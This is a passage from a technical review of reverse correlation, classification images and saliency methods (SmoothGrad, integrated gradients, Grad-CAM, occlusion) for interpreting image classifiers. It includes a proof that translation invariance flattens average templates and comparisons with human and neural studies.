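| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

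A difference in architecture could have explained the contrast, so Song and colleagues also tested VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained to classify objects. Its map also differed greatly from the human one. They concluded that experience in identifying individual faces had produced VGG-Face's human-like map.

The agreement between VGG-Face and people on coarse features is solid, but the low correlations for fine detail are harder to interpret. At 32 cycles, none of the 3,072 components had a statistically significant effect on VGG-Face's answers, so the correlation of 0.11 may reflect little more than sampling error in both sets of results.

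The AlexNet result can also be read in more than one way. Song and colleagues used each map as a template for 26,902 aligned photographs of faces and measured how far apart the average scores for female and male faces were, in standard deviations. The VGG-Face map separated them by 1.62 and the human map by 1.58. A scrambled map gave 0.30, and AlexNet's gave −0.35, a small separation in the wrong direction. Yet AlexNet classified almost nine in ten faces correctly. Its map therefore left out most of what the network used on real photographs, so the map can't show how AlexNet's rule differs from a person's. AlexNet may have relied on features that no single template can represent, or it may have treated the noisy average face differently from an ordinary photograph. It did have a bias towards "male" on the noisy faces, so Song and colleagues had to move its cut-off to its average response.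 The same change made almost no difference to VGG-Face's map.

Mapping people's strategies for individual photographs takes far more effort. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, needed about 36,000 trials for 40 images, even though they revealed random parts of each photograph instead of adding noise. They proposed using networks' sensitivity maps as candidates for people's strategies. Their method shows people only the pixels that a network's map marks as important, and checks whether they find the same images easy or hard as they do with the full photographs.

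Networks can also replace human judges of what a classification image looks like. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, had people memorise a face, obtained classification images of their memories, and used a face-recognition network to compare these with the original. The similarity levelled off after about 200 trials, but the network did not always identify the face participants had memorised. Automatic comparison is more consistent than a person's judgement of the maps, but it introduces errors of its own.

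### Other classifiers and noise in feature space

Reverse correlation also works on classifiers that have no gradient. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of it to a support vector machine, a classifier that predates deep networks. The classifier used 15-second recordings of 22 women to judge whether the speaker had slept normally or had spent two nights with at most three hours of sleep. Its balanced accuracy was 77%, but fell to 56% for speakers left out of training. The analysis traced its decisions to changes in the slow rhythms of speech and in voice quality. Subtracting the recordings made before and after sleep loss had shown no obvious structure.

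Thoret had helped develop the technique three years earlier on a convolutional network for written digits, a support vector machine that separated speech from music, and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that recognised stages of sleep. The researchers added random values to the input or multiplied it by a random mask, which hides some parts and leaves others visible. They also distinguished two kinds of information that a map can show, because a map of one kind can look wrong to someone expecting the other. Discriminative information is the parts of the input that most affect the decision, while represented information is the features most typical of each class. For a classifier that has to tell 1 from 7, the top bar of the 7 is discriminative, while the long stroke is typical of both digits and helps little in telling them apart.

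The noise can also be drawn in a space of image features instead of in pixels. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick and colleagues drew 150,000 random points in such spaces, including one from the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet and another from a hand-designed description of edges. An algorithm converted each point back into an image, and online workers said whether they saw, for example, a car. The template was the usual difference between the "yes" and "no" averages, taken over feature values instead of pixels.

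The observers here were people, and the network only supplied the features. The templates could find objects in real photographs, although nobody had seen a photograph of the target. The measure was average precision, which is 100 when every picture containing the object ranks above every picture without it. With network features, the television template scored 23.8 against 2.6 by chance, and the fire hydrant template scored 5.9 against 0.3. The bottle template barely beat chance, at 6.0 against 4.5, apparently because it was biased towards blue objects.

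The templates also differed between groups of people. When workers looked for sports balls, the template from workers in India showed a red ball, while the one from workers in the United States showed an orange or brown ball. Vondrick and colleagues linked these colors to cricket, American football and basketball.

Borji and Lin ran a similar experiment with a network as the observer. They averaged the activity in the sixth convolutional layer over all the noise images that their CIFAR-10 network had labelled "car". Adding this average to the layer's activity for a photograph of a frog changed the network's label to "car". The averages worked better for some classes than for others, but the example shows that averaging responses to noise can reveal a direction in a network's activity that affects its decision on a real photograph, even when the corresponding average of pixels shows nothing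 recognizable.

### The objection that noise is unlike any photograph

By Stein's lemma, reverse correlation measures the average gradient over noise images. A deep network need not have a similar gradient on photographs, which it was trained on and which people usually want explained. Vondrick and colleagues similarly noted that random pixels almost never form a natural image, and that the random features they used as noise, though closer, may still not cover the full range of natural images.

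The problem is worse in large images. If each pixel value receives noise with standard deviation σ, the noise along a template of length 1 is typically about σ, while the whole noise pattern has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. So for each unit that random noise moves an image along the template, it typically moves the image about 388 units in directions perpendicular to the template. This extra movement doesn't affect a linear classifier's output, but a deep network may behave quite differently on the resulting image.

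The digit experiments show how poorly the maps can transfer to real digits. Borji and Lin mixed equal parts of a noise average and another image and recorded how often the network gave the average's label. It did so 20.7% of the time when the other image was fresh noise, but only 10.2% of the time, about chance, when it was a real digit. Some of this drop is expected, since a real digit contains strong evidence for its own class. But when mean training images were mixed with real digits in the same proportion, the network gave the mean image's label 28% of the time.

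Networks can also give a default answer when an input has no recognisable content. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked six vision models to sort images into "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". One model, Qwen2-VL, labelled all 400 single-colour patches "human" when the question described the categories as kinds of face, but none of them "human" when it gave only the category names. Such a default makes the frequency of a label poor evidence of resemblance, although it does not by itself create a false template, because a constant answer doesn't correlate with the noise. Borji and Lin suggested that their network classified most noise as 8 because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits, but 8 may have been the default.

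Including altered images in training can prevent such failures. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025) compared the features that rats and VGG-16 used to tell two objects apart. Simple classifiers read the network's answer from each of its layers. Both the rats and the network had to identify partly hidden objects. When the training images did not include any, the classifiers gave every partly hidden object the same label. Adding such images solved the problem, and the comparison then showed that rats relied on the same features across views more consistently than the network did. This remedy has a serious drawback for a classifier already in use, because retraining it produces a different classifier to explain.

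Noise maps can still be useful despite this objection. When Borji and Lin trained a network to tell 1 from 7, pure noise gave a fainter map than noise mixed with real digits, but the two maps looked alike. Noise also revealed the planted marks without any clean or marked photographs. Because pure noise contains no objects, it cannot introduce the peculiarities of a particular photo collection into the map. Vondrick and colleagues avoided real images for this reason. For a small network and a feature in a fixed place, noise seems to have been close enough to the digits to give a useful map.

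An experimenter can also stay closer to real images by adding weaker noise to a photograph. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* offers a way to judge how weak it should be. For each layer, the researchers found the noise level at which the correlation between the responses to a clean image and to the same image in noise fell to 0.5. Recording only labels would reveal almost nothing, because weak noise rarely changes a confident decision, but class scores change with even the smallest noise. As the noise shrinks, however, the average approaches the gradient at that photograph, which takes far less computation to obtain directly if the network's weights are available.

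## Why translation invariance erases the average template

Reverse correlation can fail even with unlimited trials and noise perfectly suited to the classifier. If a class score does not depend on where an object appears, the average contains a copy of the template at every position, and these copies add up to a uniform image.

### A flat classification image

The cleanest case is a circular shift, in which pixels that leave the image at one edge come back at the opposite edge. Suppose that f(Tx) = f(x) for every such shift T. Suppose also that the noise has a mean of zero and the same statistics everywhere, so that a shifted pattern Tz is exactly as likely as z. White noise meets this condition, and so does noise with correlated pixels if the correlation depends only on how far apart two pixels lie and in what direction. Let C = E[f(z) z] be the classification image that reverse correlation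 approaches as the number of trials grows. Then

T C = E[f(z) Tz] = E[f(Tz) Tz] = E[f(z) z] = C.

The first step holds because shifting an average is the same as averaging shifted patterns. The second holds because shifting the input doesn't change f's output, and the third because Tz and z have the same distribution. So no shift changes C. Since a shift can move any pixel to any other pixel's position, all the pixels of C have the same value.

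That value is E[f(z) m(z)], where m(z) is the mean brightness of the noise pattern. The classification image is therefore determined by one number, which measures how strongly the score rises or falls with overall brightness. A colour image has three such numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so its classification image is a single uniform colour.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's inner workings. It applies to both maximum and average pooling, and to both scores and labels coded as 1 and 0. Running more trials only reduces the sampling error around the flat value.

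The same argument applies to any other change that leaves the score and the noise statistics unchanged. If an image and its mirror image get the same score, C must be mirror-symmetric, similar to Johnson's two-headed horse. If a noise pattern and its negative get the same score, C must be zero.

### Four pixels in a ring

Take an image of four pixels arranged in a ring, so that the first pixel follows the fourth, and let

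f(x) = the largest of x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₁.

This is a tiny convolutional network. It applies the filter (1, −1) at every position and then takes the global maximum, so its score measures the sharpest drop from bright to dark.

| Image | Class score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 0 0 0 | 3 | 1 −1 0 0 |
| 0 3 0 0 | 3 | 0 1 −1 0 |
| 0 0 3 0 | 3 | 0 0 1 −1 |
| 0 0 0 3 | 3 | −1 0 0 1 |
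| Average of the four | 3 | 0 0 0 0 |

At x = (0, 3, 0, 0), the gradient is (0, 1, −1, 0), which is the template at the position of the sharpest drop. In white noise, the sharpest drop is equally likely to occur at each of the four positions, so each of the four gradients has probability one quarter. Their average is exactly zero, even though the gradient for every noise image contains the template. By Stein's lemma, the classification image for Gaussian noise is proportional to this average, so it is also zero.

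Partial invariance can produce a misleading map, which is worse than a blank one. Suppose a detector searches only four neighbouring positions in a longer row and finds its best match equally often at each. Four copies of the template 1 −1, each shifted by one pixel, add up to 1 0 0 0 −1 because the inner entries cancel. A reader of this map would conclude that the detector compares two pixels four places apart, although it only compares neighbours.

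### What second-order averages keep

Spike-triggered covariance can succeed where the ordinary average is zero, but it recovers much less from a system that ignores position. Let M = E[f(z)(zzᵀ − σ²I)] be the second-order average. The same three steps of the proof give T M Tᵀ = M, so the entry for two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. M is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place along. For the ring with σ = 1, the first row is (0.416, −0.184, −0.049, −0.184).

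Every circulant matrix has the same eigenvectors, which are sinusoids. Spike-triggered covariance would therefore produce stripes for any shift-invariant classifier, whatever its template. Only the eigenvalues contain information about the classifier, and there is at most one for each spatial frequency. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, this reduces the 307,720 distinct entries of an ordinary covariance matrix to 394 numbers.

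On the ring, the eigenvalues are 0 for uniform brightness, 0.465 for one cycle around the ring and 0.735 for two. The template (1, −1, 0, 0) has power 0, 2 and 4 at these frequencies, so the eigenvalues roughly track how much of each frequency the template contains. They don't capture its phase, which is how the light and dark bands of different frequencies line up.

Without phase, first-order and second-order averages cannot distinguish a template from its opposite. For example, a detector for the sharpest rise from dark to bright gives z the score that the original detector gives −z. Since zzᵀ is the same for z and −z, the two detectors have the same matrix M, and both have a classification image of zero.

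The circulant result also appears in *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which measures how similar the layers of two networks are. This comparison requires very large covariance matrices. The paper proves that if a data set contains every shifted copy of each image, and the layers treat opposite edges of an image as joined, the covariance matrix of a feature map is circulant. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of sinusoids, then makes the matrix diagonal, so the comparison takes much less computation. The lemma concerns the activity that images produce inside a network rather than noise weighted by a class score, but its proof uses the same symmetry. The paper also reports that the transformed matrix for an ImageNet network was nearly diagonal without the added shifts, so ordinary photographs come close to satisfying the condition.

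Some vision researchers discard position on purpose. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* computed the power spectrum of each noise pattern, which records the pattern's strength at every frequency and orientation, and averaged the spectra according to the observer's answers. For a shift-invariant classifier, this procedure would give the same information as the eigenvalues of M without requiring that large matrix.

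### Complex cells

Neurophysiologists met a local version of the problem in complex cells, which are common in the primary visual cortex (V1). A complex cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall within its receptive field. The standard model of its response is

r = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are the same patch of stripes displaced by a quarter of a cycle. When the stripes in the image move, one term grows as the other shrinks, and the sum stays about the same. The squares make the spike-triggered average zero.

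The covariance does work for complex cells. *Estimating invariant dimensions in V2* (Hosoya, Sasaki and Ohzawa, 2013) notes that it has recovered their components at different phases. This is possible because a complex cell ignores the phase of the stripes but not the position of the whole patch, so the eigenvectors are local patches instead of stripes across the entire image. Hosoya et al. consider the method unsuitable for direct use on cells in V2, the next visual area.

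A more general approach replaces linear templates with a quadratic formula. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses to Natural Signals*, point out that when a cell's responses have an invariance, multiplying the stimulus x by a few templates typically cannot isolate what the cell responds to. They instead search for the matrix K that makes xᵀKx most informative about when the cell fires. The complex-cell model is the case K = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ.

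Quadratic formulas suit stripes because a small shift of a stripe pattern only changes its phase. *Linear and non-linear properties of feature selectivity in V4 neurons*, a study of an area further along the visual pathway, explains that ignoring phase gives tolerance to shifts for patterns with a narrow range of frequencies, but that a complex feature depends on the phase relations between frequencies. Coarse and fine components form a corner, for example, only when they line up at one point. A classifier for cars or frogs presumably relies on many such features, so its power spectrum would be a poor substitute for its template.

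### Observers who are unsure of the position

In psychology, the same blurring arises when an observer doesn't know where a target will appear. The observer has to compare the template with every likely position and, in the usual model, answers according to the best match. Tjan and Nandy (2006), in *Classification Images with Uncertainty*, showed that such an observer's classification image consists of the templates for all those positions, superimposed.

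In *Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic, non-linearity*, Neri (2010) varied how uncertain observers were about a target's position. On each trial, one of ten observers saw two brief displays of 27 vertical bars with random brightness and chose the display in which a bar had been made brighter. Red markers showed whether the brightened bar could be only the middle one, or any of the middle 3, the middle 9 or all 27. Over more than 110,000 trials, the classification image for a known position had a sharp peak with a shallow dip on each side. With all 27 positions possible, it spread across the entire display and was about a tenth as strong.

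The observers were still using a template. Neri took the noise from the displays that contained the target, shifted each pattern so that the targets lined up, and averaged again. Sharp peaks returned at every level of uncertainty.

A flat average doesn't necessarily mean that an observer performs badly. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014) compared people with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the image. In one task, people decided whether a faint blob was present at a marked point. In another, they had to click on a blob that could be centred on any of 16,384 pixels. Their efficiency, based on how much contrast the ideal observer needed to match their accuracy, ranged from 35% to 59% in the first task and from 63% to 82% in the second. Yet averaging the noise without regard to the blob's position would reveal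 almost nothing about the template people used in the second task.

Experimenters can test whether an observer uses several shifted templates by sorting trials by where the signal appeared. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, showed people a white square at one of four places in noise and asked only whether it was in the top or bottom half. An observer with a single "top" template would give equal weight to the top left and top right wherever the square was, whereas an observer with a template for each place would give more weight to the place where the square appeared. In simulations, the ratio of the two weights was exactly 1 for the first strategy and about 2.5 for the second. The ratio was also about 2.5 for four people who each completed 4,000 trials. The two models strongly predicted opposite answers on only 135 trials, and people's answers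 matched the several-template model on 113 of them.

### Fixing the position with a strong signal

Tjan and Nandy's remedy, known as signal clamping, is to present a strong signal at a known place. The flatness proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that shifting the noise leaves the score unchanged. With a base image x₀ in the display, shifting the noise alone changes how the two overlap. Write C(x₀) = E[f(x₀ + z) z] for the classification image around x₀. For a shift-invariant f, the same steps as before give

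C(Tx₀) = T C(x₀).

So the classification image moves with the base image instead of being flat. This is also the pattern that Gold and colleagues looked for.

The ring shows how strong the signal has to be. The second position holds a bright pixel of height A, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. The drop just after the bright pixel is the sharpest on more than 80% of trials when A = 3, and on more than 99% when A = 6. At A = 6, each entry of the classification image is within 0.02 of the template (0, 1, −1, 0).

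A weak signal gives a different and misleading picture. For small A, the classification image is approximately A times the second row of M, or A × (−0.18, 0.42, −0.18, −0.05). This is symmetric about the bright pixel, so we cannot use it to tell a fall in brightness from a rise. A weak signal only shifts the odds among the competing positions, and the average still mixes several copies of the template.

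Neri raised the same difficulty as a general objection to signal clamping. Neri's calculations indicate that, except under limited conditions, the method returns something closer to the template's autocorrelation, which is the template compared with shifted copies of itself, than to the template itself. Autocorrelation contains the same information as the power spectrum, so it too lacks phase. In human experiments the signal can't be made much stronger, because the method depends on mistakes and a very strong signal produces none. According to Abbey and Eckstein, Tjan and Nandy analysed the noise over the target on trials with wrong answers, and this worked well in several detection and discrimination tasks. A classifier's class score changes with the noise even when the label does not, so the method can use a strong signal without needing mistakes.

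Neri also questioned whether people choose the best match at all. The results better fit a model that first exaggerates the bright parts of the display, then applies a filter and adds up the evidence from all positions. The flatness proof applies to either model if it treats all positions alike, but clamping is easiest to interpret when one position determines the response. Many networks average over positions instead, so copies of the template at other positions still contribute to the classification image. Far from the signal, their combined contribution is nearly uniform, so the experimenter can measure the average without a signal and subtract it.

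### Estimating the position

When no signal marks the position, an experimenter can try to infer it from the noise or image itself by finding the patch of each image that best matches a provisional template, then aligning and averaging those patches. This risks the error described in *Structure from Noise*, in which the average merely reproduces the template. The same alignment procedure has to be used for images that did and did not produce a response, so that the bias it creates cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

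Eickenberg, Rowekamp and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing Responses of Translation-Invariant Neurons to Natural Stimuli*, built this safeguard into a method that they call maximally informative invariant dimensions. It alternates between two steps:

1. For every image, find the shift at which the current template matches best, and record the strength of that match.
2. Change the template so that the match strengths for images that produced a spike differ as much as possible from the match strengths for all images.

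The first test of the new method used a simulated cell that fired if a curved pattern appeared at any of nine positions in frames of natural films. A method that assumed a fixed position produced a smear that didn't show even the rough shape of the pattern. The new method's estimate had a dot product of about 0.90 with the true template, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it captured 96–97% of the available information about the spikes.

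The method requires a guess about which positions the cell covers. When Eickenberg and colleagues assumed a grid of 25 positions instead of the correct nine, the dot product fell to between 0.78 and 0.79 and the share of information fell to about 83%. Because the results depend on the grid, comparing grids can reveal how finely a cell samples positions. For a simulated cell with nine positions, the correct grid clearly performed best. For one with 25, the comparison ruled out nine but could not distinguish 25 from 81.

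In recordings from complex cells in V1, a single template with free position described most cells significantly better than several templates in fixed positions. Sharpee (2013) then applied the approach to V4. Many cells there tolerated only limited shifts, and relatively few were highly invariant. Cells that preferred tighter curves tolerated smaller shifts. A flat average is therefore the extreme case, and the average for most of these V4 cells would be a blur of limited extent.

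Convolutional subunit models assume one or more small filters that repeat across the image, followed by a nonlinear step and a weighted sum over positions. They learn the filters and weights together from the responses. For an image classifier, this means fitting a small convolutional network to a large one. This can recover a readable template where averaging returns nothing, but the template depends on the assumed number and size of filters. Two filters cannot capture a class that needs fifty, and the fitted filters may not correspond to anything in the original network.

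### Third-order averages

Another remedy, which requires no assumption about position, is to average f(z) times products of three pixels. These averages keep information about phase even when f ignores shifts. On the ring with σ = 1, the average of f(z) z₁z₂(z₁ − z₂) is −0.28 for the detector of falls in brightness and +0.28 for the detector of rises. First-order and second-order averages are the same for both detectors. The signs differ because negating the noise turns falls into rises and reverses the sign of a product of three values.

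The number of third-order averages grows quickly with image size. Even if triples of pixels that are shifted copies of each other are counted only once, a grey 28 × 28 image has about 100,000 of these averages, and a grey 224 × 224 image has about 420 million. Each average also needs many trials because products of three random values vary widely. If a class has several templates, their contributions add together, and the experimenter still has to separate them. Clamping or fitting a model is usually more practical when the experimenter has any idea where to look or what to look for.

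### Digits, faces and photographs

The successful experiments on trained networks largely avoided the problem. Handwritten digits in MNIST are centred, so Borji and Lin's network had little need to tolerate large shifts, and its coarse grid of positions let it learn separate weights for strokes at the top and bottom. The planted marks stayed in one corner. Song and colleagues added their noise to an aligned average face, which served much the same purpose as a clamping signal. Even a shift-invariant network could have produced a structured map in that experiment, because the base face supplied the positions of the eyes and mouth.

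The failure on CIFAR-10 is harder to assign to one cause. The network for photographs had the same grid, so built-in invariance cannot explain why its maps were less readable, but learned invariance might. Objects in the photographs vary in position, and many researchers add more variation during training. Raghu and colleagues, for instance, trained their CIFAR-10 networks on randomly shifted photographs. Their convolutional network ended in fully connected layers, which could have treated positions differently, but training on shifted photographs rewards similar scores wherever the object is.

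Cars vary in more than position. A car may also face left or right and may be lighter or darker than the road. A classifier that accepts all these versions has several templates that partly cancel, for the reasons given in the more general form of the flatness proof. Invariance to all these changes is a more plausible explanation than invariance to shifts alone.

A shortage of trials is a weak explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. If a class had a single fixed template and the network assigned it a tenth of the million noise images, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 10 per pixel value, according to the formulas for a linear observer. With 1% of the images, the ratio would still be nearly 5. A shortage of trials could matter only if a fixed template accounted for a very small part of the network's decisions. If it accounted for 1% of the variation, for example, the ratio for the class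 with a tenth of the images would fall to about 1.

Another serious possible explanation for the missing template is that noise is unnatural. Eickenberg and colleagues chose natural films partly because white noise drives higher visual cells poorly. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports that even complex cells in V1 were more sensitive to their preferred features in natural images than in random ones, although the researchers had matched the contrast of those features frame by frame. A network could likewise respond weakly to a wheel shape in noise and strongly to the same shape in a photograph.

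But one of Borji and Lin's results counts against this rival explanation. White noise revealed the H planted on photographs of birds, so it can expose a feature that a network learned from photographs if the feature stays in one place. This evidence isn't decisive, because a planted letter is far more uniform than anything that distinguishes birds from cats in ordinary photographs. Still, it makes variation in position and appearance the best single explanation for why the CIFAR-10 maps are unreadable.

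Those maps classified photographs well above chance, but flat maps might do so too, because a flat map still has an average colour, and colour alone can separate some ships and aeroplanes from some frogs. Subtracting the mean red, green and blue from each map and repeating the test would show how much of the accuracy came from spatial structure.

On ImageNet, invariance probably mattered less than the architectures suggest. ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet all average over positions before the final decision, so by the theorem, their maps should be nearly flat for full-sized noise. However, Borji and Lin used 32 × 32 images, and ResNet-152 reduces width and height by a factor of 32 before it pools. If the images entered at that size, there was only one position left to average over. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet failed because their labels never varied. Small, unsuitable noise and too few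 images for many of the labels are enough to explain the poor results. With better noise and more trials, invariance would then become the limit.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Varying the position of the planted mark would separate the explanations. The experimenter would train one network on photographs in which a small x in a fixed corner changes the label, and a second on photographs in which the same x can appear anywhere. Both networks would have the same architecture and be tested with the same white noise for the same number of trials. For the second network, the experimenter would also paste a strong x at a random but recorded place in each noise image, then average the class scores twice, once with the noise unshifted and once after lining up the marks.

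| If the main obstacle is | Fixed x, noise alone | Moving x, noise alone | Pasted x, not lined up | Pasted x, lined up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to position | Visible | Flat | Flat | Visible |
| Too few trials | Faint | Faint | Faint | Faint |
| Unnatural noise | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The last two columns are the most informative because they come from the same trials. If lining up the noise brings out the mark, neither the number of trials nor the kind of noise can explain why the mark is missing from the other average. If the mark is faint in all four columns, more trials should sharpen it. If unnatural noise has hidden the mark, it should appear when weak noise is added to photographs instead of being shown alone. Borji and Lin's planted H suggests what the first column would look like.

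The same double analysis would work for ordinary classes if the experimenter knew where the object was in each photograph. The result would be harder to interpret, because cars aligned by position would still include both front and side views. Grouping similar photographs would reduce this mixing. Analyzing a single photograph would eliminate it, but the resulting map would apply only to that photograph.

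## Measuring sensitivity around a single image

Starting from one real photograph removes much of the mixing that ruins an average template, because the photograph fixes where the object is and which way it faces. Gradient methods use the network's weights to calculate how tiny changes to the photograph would affect the class score. Masking methods cover parts of the photograph and measure how the score changes, so they need only the score. Both produce a sensitivity map for that photograph.

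### The gradient map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maps the gradient at a colour photograph x₀ by keeping one number per pixel, the largest absolute value among its red, green and blue gradients. This discards the sign of the gradient, which shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. Discarding the sign often gives clearer pictures. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests this is because an object such as a ball can be darker or lighter than its background, so the same evidence for "ball" produces negative gradients in one photograph and positive ones in another. In MNIST, handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign is worth keeping.

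The brightest points tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used this to enter the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, with a network that had learned only from image labels. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. Because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they then used a segmentation program to extend the object to neighbouring areas of similar colour. Their error rate with five guesses per image was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method also learned from marked object locations.

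Gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues attributed this to rapid changes in the gradient. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Such fluctuations are expected in a network that sets negative values to zero between layers, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle could still be accurate, since the network may depend on scattered pixels.

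Gradient maps also fail when a score saturates, meaning that it stops rising once there is enough evidence. Take an image of three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1.

If all three pixels have the value 1, the first two supply twice the evidence needed and the third is irrelevant. A small change to any pixel leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The map therefore doesn't distinguish the two pixels that produced the score from the irrelevant one.

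### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

SmoothGrad(x₀) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x₀ + zₖ),

where each zₖ is a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a sample of 200 images, the maps highlighted objects more coherently than plain gradients did, especially against uniform backgrounds. They judged this by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, so a clean map partly reflects how the network was trained.

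The averaged map describes a neighbourhood of the photograph, not just the photograph itself. The noise level sets the size of that neighbourhood, and the level that gives the best-looking map varies between images. SmoothGrad also does little to solve saturation. In the three-pixel example with σ = 0.2, the noise brings x₁ + x₂ below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, so the map is still almost zero.

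The noise also pushes some pixels beyond the range of any real image. For a black pixel, half the noisy values are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such values, puts their share at up to 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. Other variants add noise elsewhere. *NoiseGrad* adds it to the network's weights, and *FusionGrad* to both the weights and the image. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups both with SmoothGrad as methods that remove noise by adding it.

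### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually black, and brightens in a straight line until it reaches the photograph x. The value for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα,

which is the change in the pixel multiplied by its average gradient along the path.

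In the three-pixel example, the image at stage α is (α, α, α), so x₁ + x₂ = 2α.

| Part of the path | Class score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to ½ | rises from 0 to 1 | 1 1 0 |
| α from ½ to 1 | stays at 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Average over the path | | ½ ½ 0 |

Each pixel changes by 1, so the integrated gradients are also (½, ½, 0). They add up to 1, the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for almost any network because integrating a rate of change gives the total change. In practice, the method replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and users can check whether there are enough steps by testing for completeness.

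Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the straight path, the first input is always smaller, so it receives all the credit. The Shapley value, which is found by changing one input at a time and averaging over both orders, gives each input half. The straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averages over several paths can do so too. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

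Because this method multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background never appears in the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the image also copies its edges into the map, so the map can look sharp even if the gradients contain no edges.

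### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where features are more complex but still have positions. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map in that layer and Z its number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over its positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

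It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

For VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to cover the photograph. Each cell covers a block of about 16 × 16 pixels, so the map can show where a cat is but is too coarse to pick out its whiskers.

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient of the class score is the same at every position of a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map divides the class score exactly among the positions, up to a constant factor. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses this division directly.

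Networks such as VGG-16 and AlexNet have separate final weights for each location, so the division does not hold for them. A feature might raise the class score in the top half of the image and lower it in the bottom half. Its gradients could then cancel when averaged, much as the shifted templates did in the ring example, and the feature would not appear in the map.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects in ImageNet photographs. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the gradient map. CAM had an error rate of 57.2%, but it required rebuilding and retraining the network, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. These figures measure overlap with the object, not faithfulness to the classifier. A perfect map of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would score badly because it would highlight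 the snow instead of the wolf.

Grad-CAM separates classes better than some sharper maps. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that drops negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to get one that was both detailed and specific to a class, and the result for "tiger cat" showed stripes. Because the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely changed with the class, the stripes are weak evidence that the classifier used stripes to choose the label.

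### Occlusion

Covering part of the photograph requires no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a formula, the importance of position u is

R(u) = f(x) − f(x with a grey square at u).

Covering the face of a Pomeranian sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball in the picture remained visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car. Covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct class more than covering the lettering did, so strong activity inside the network was a poor guide to what mattered for the decision.

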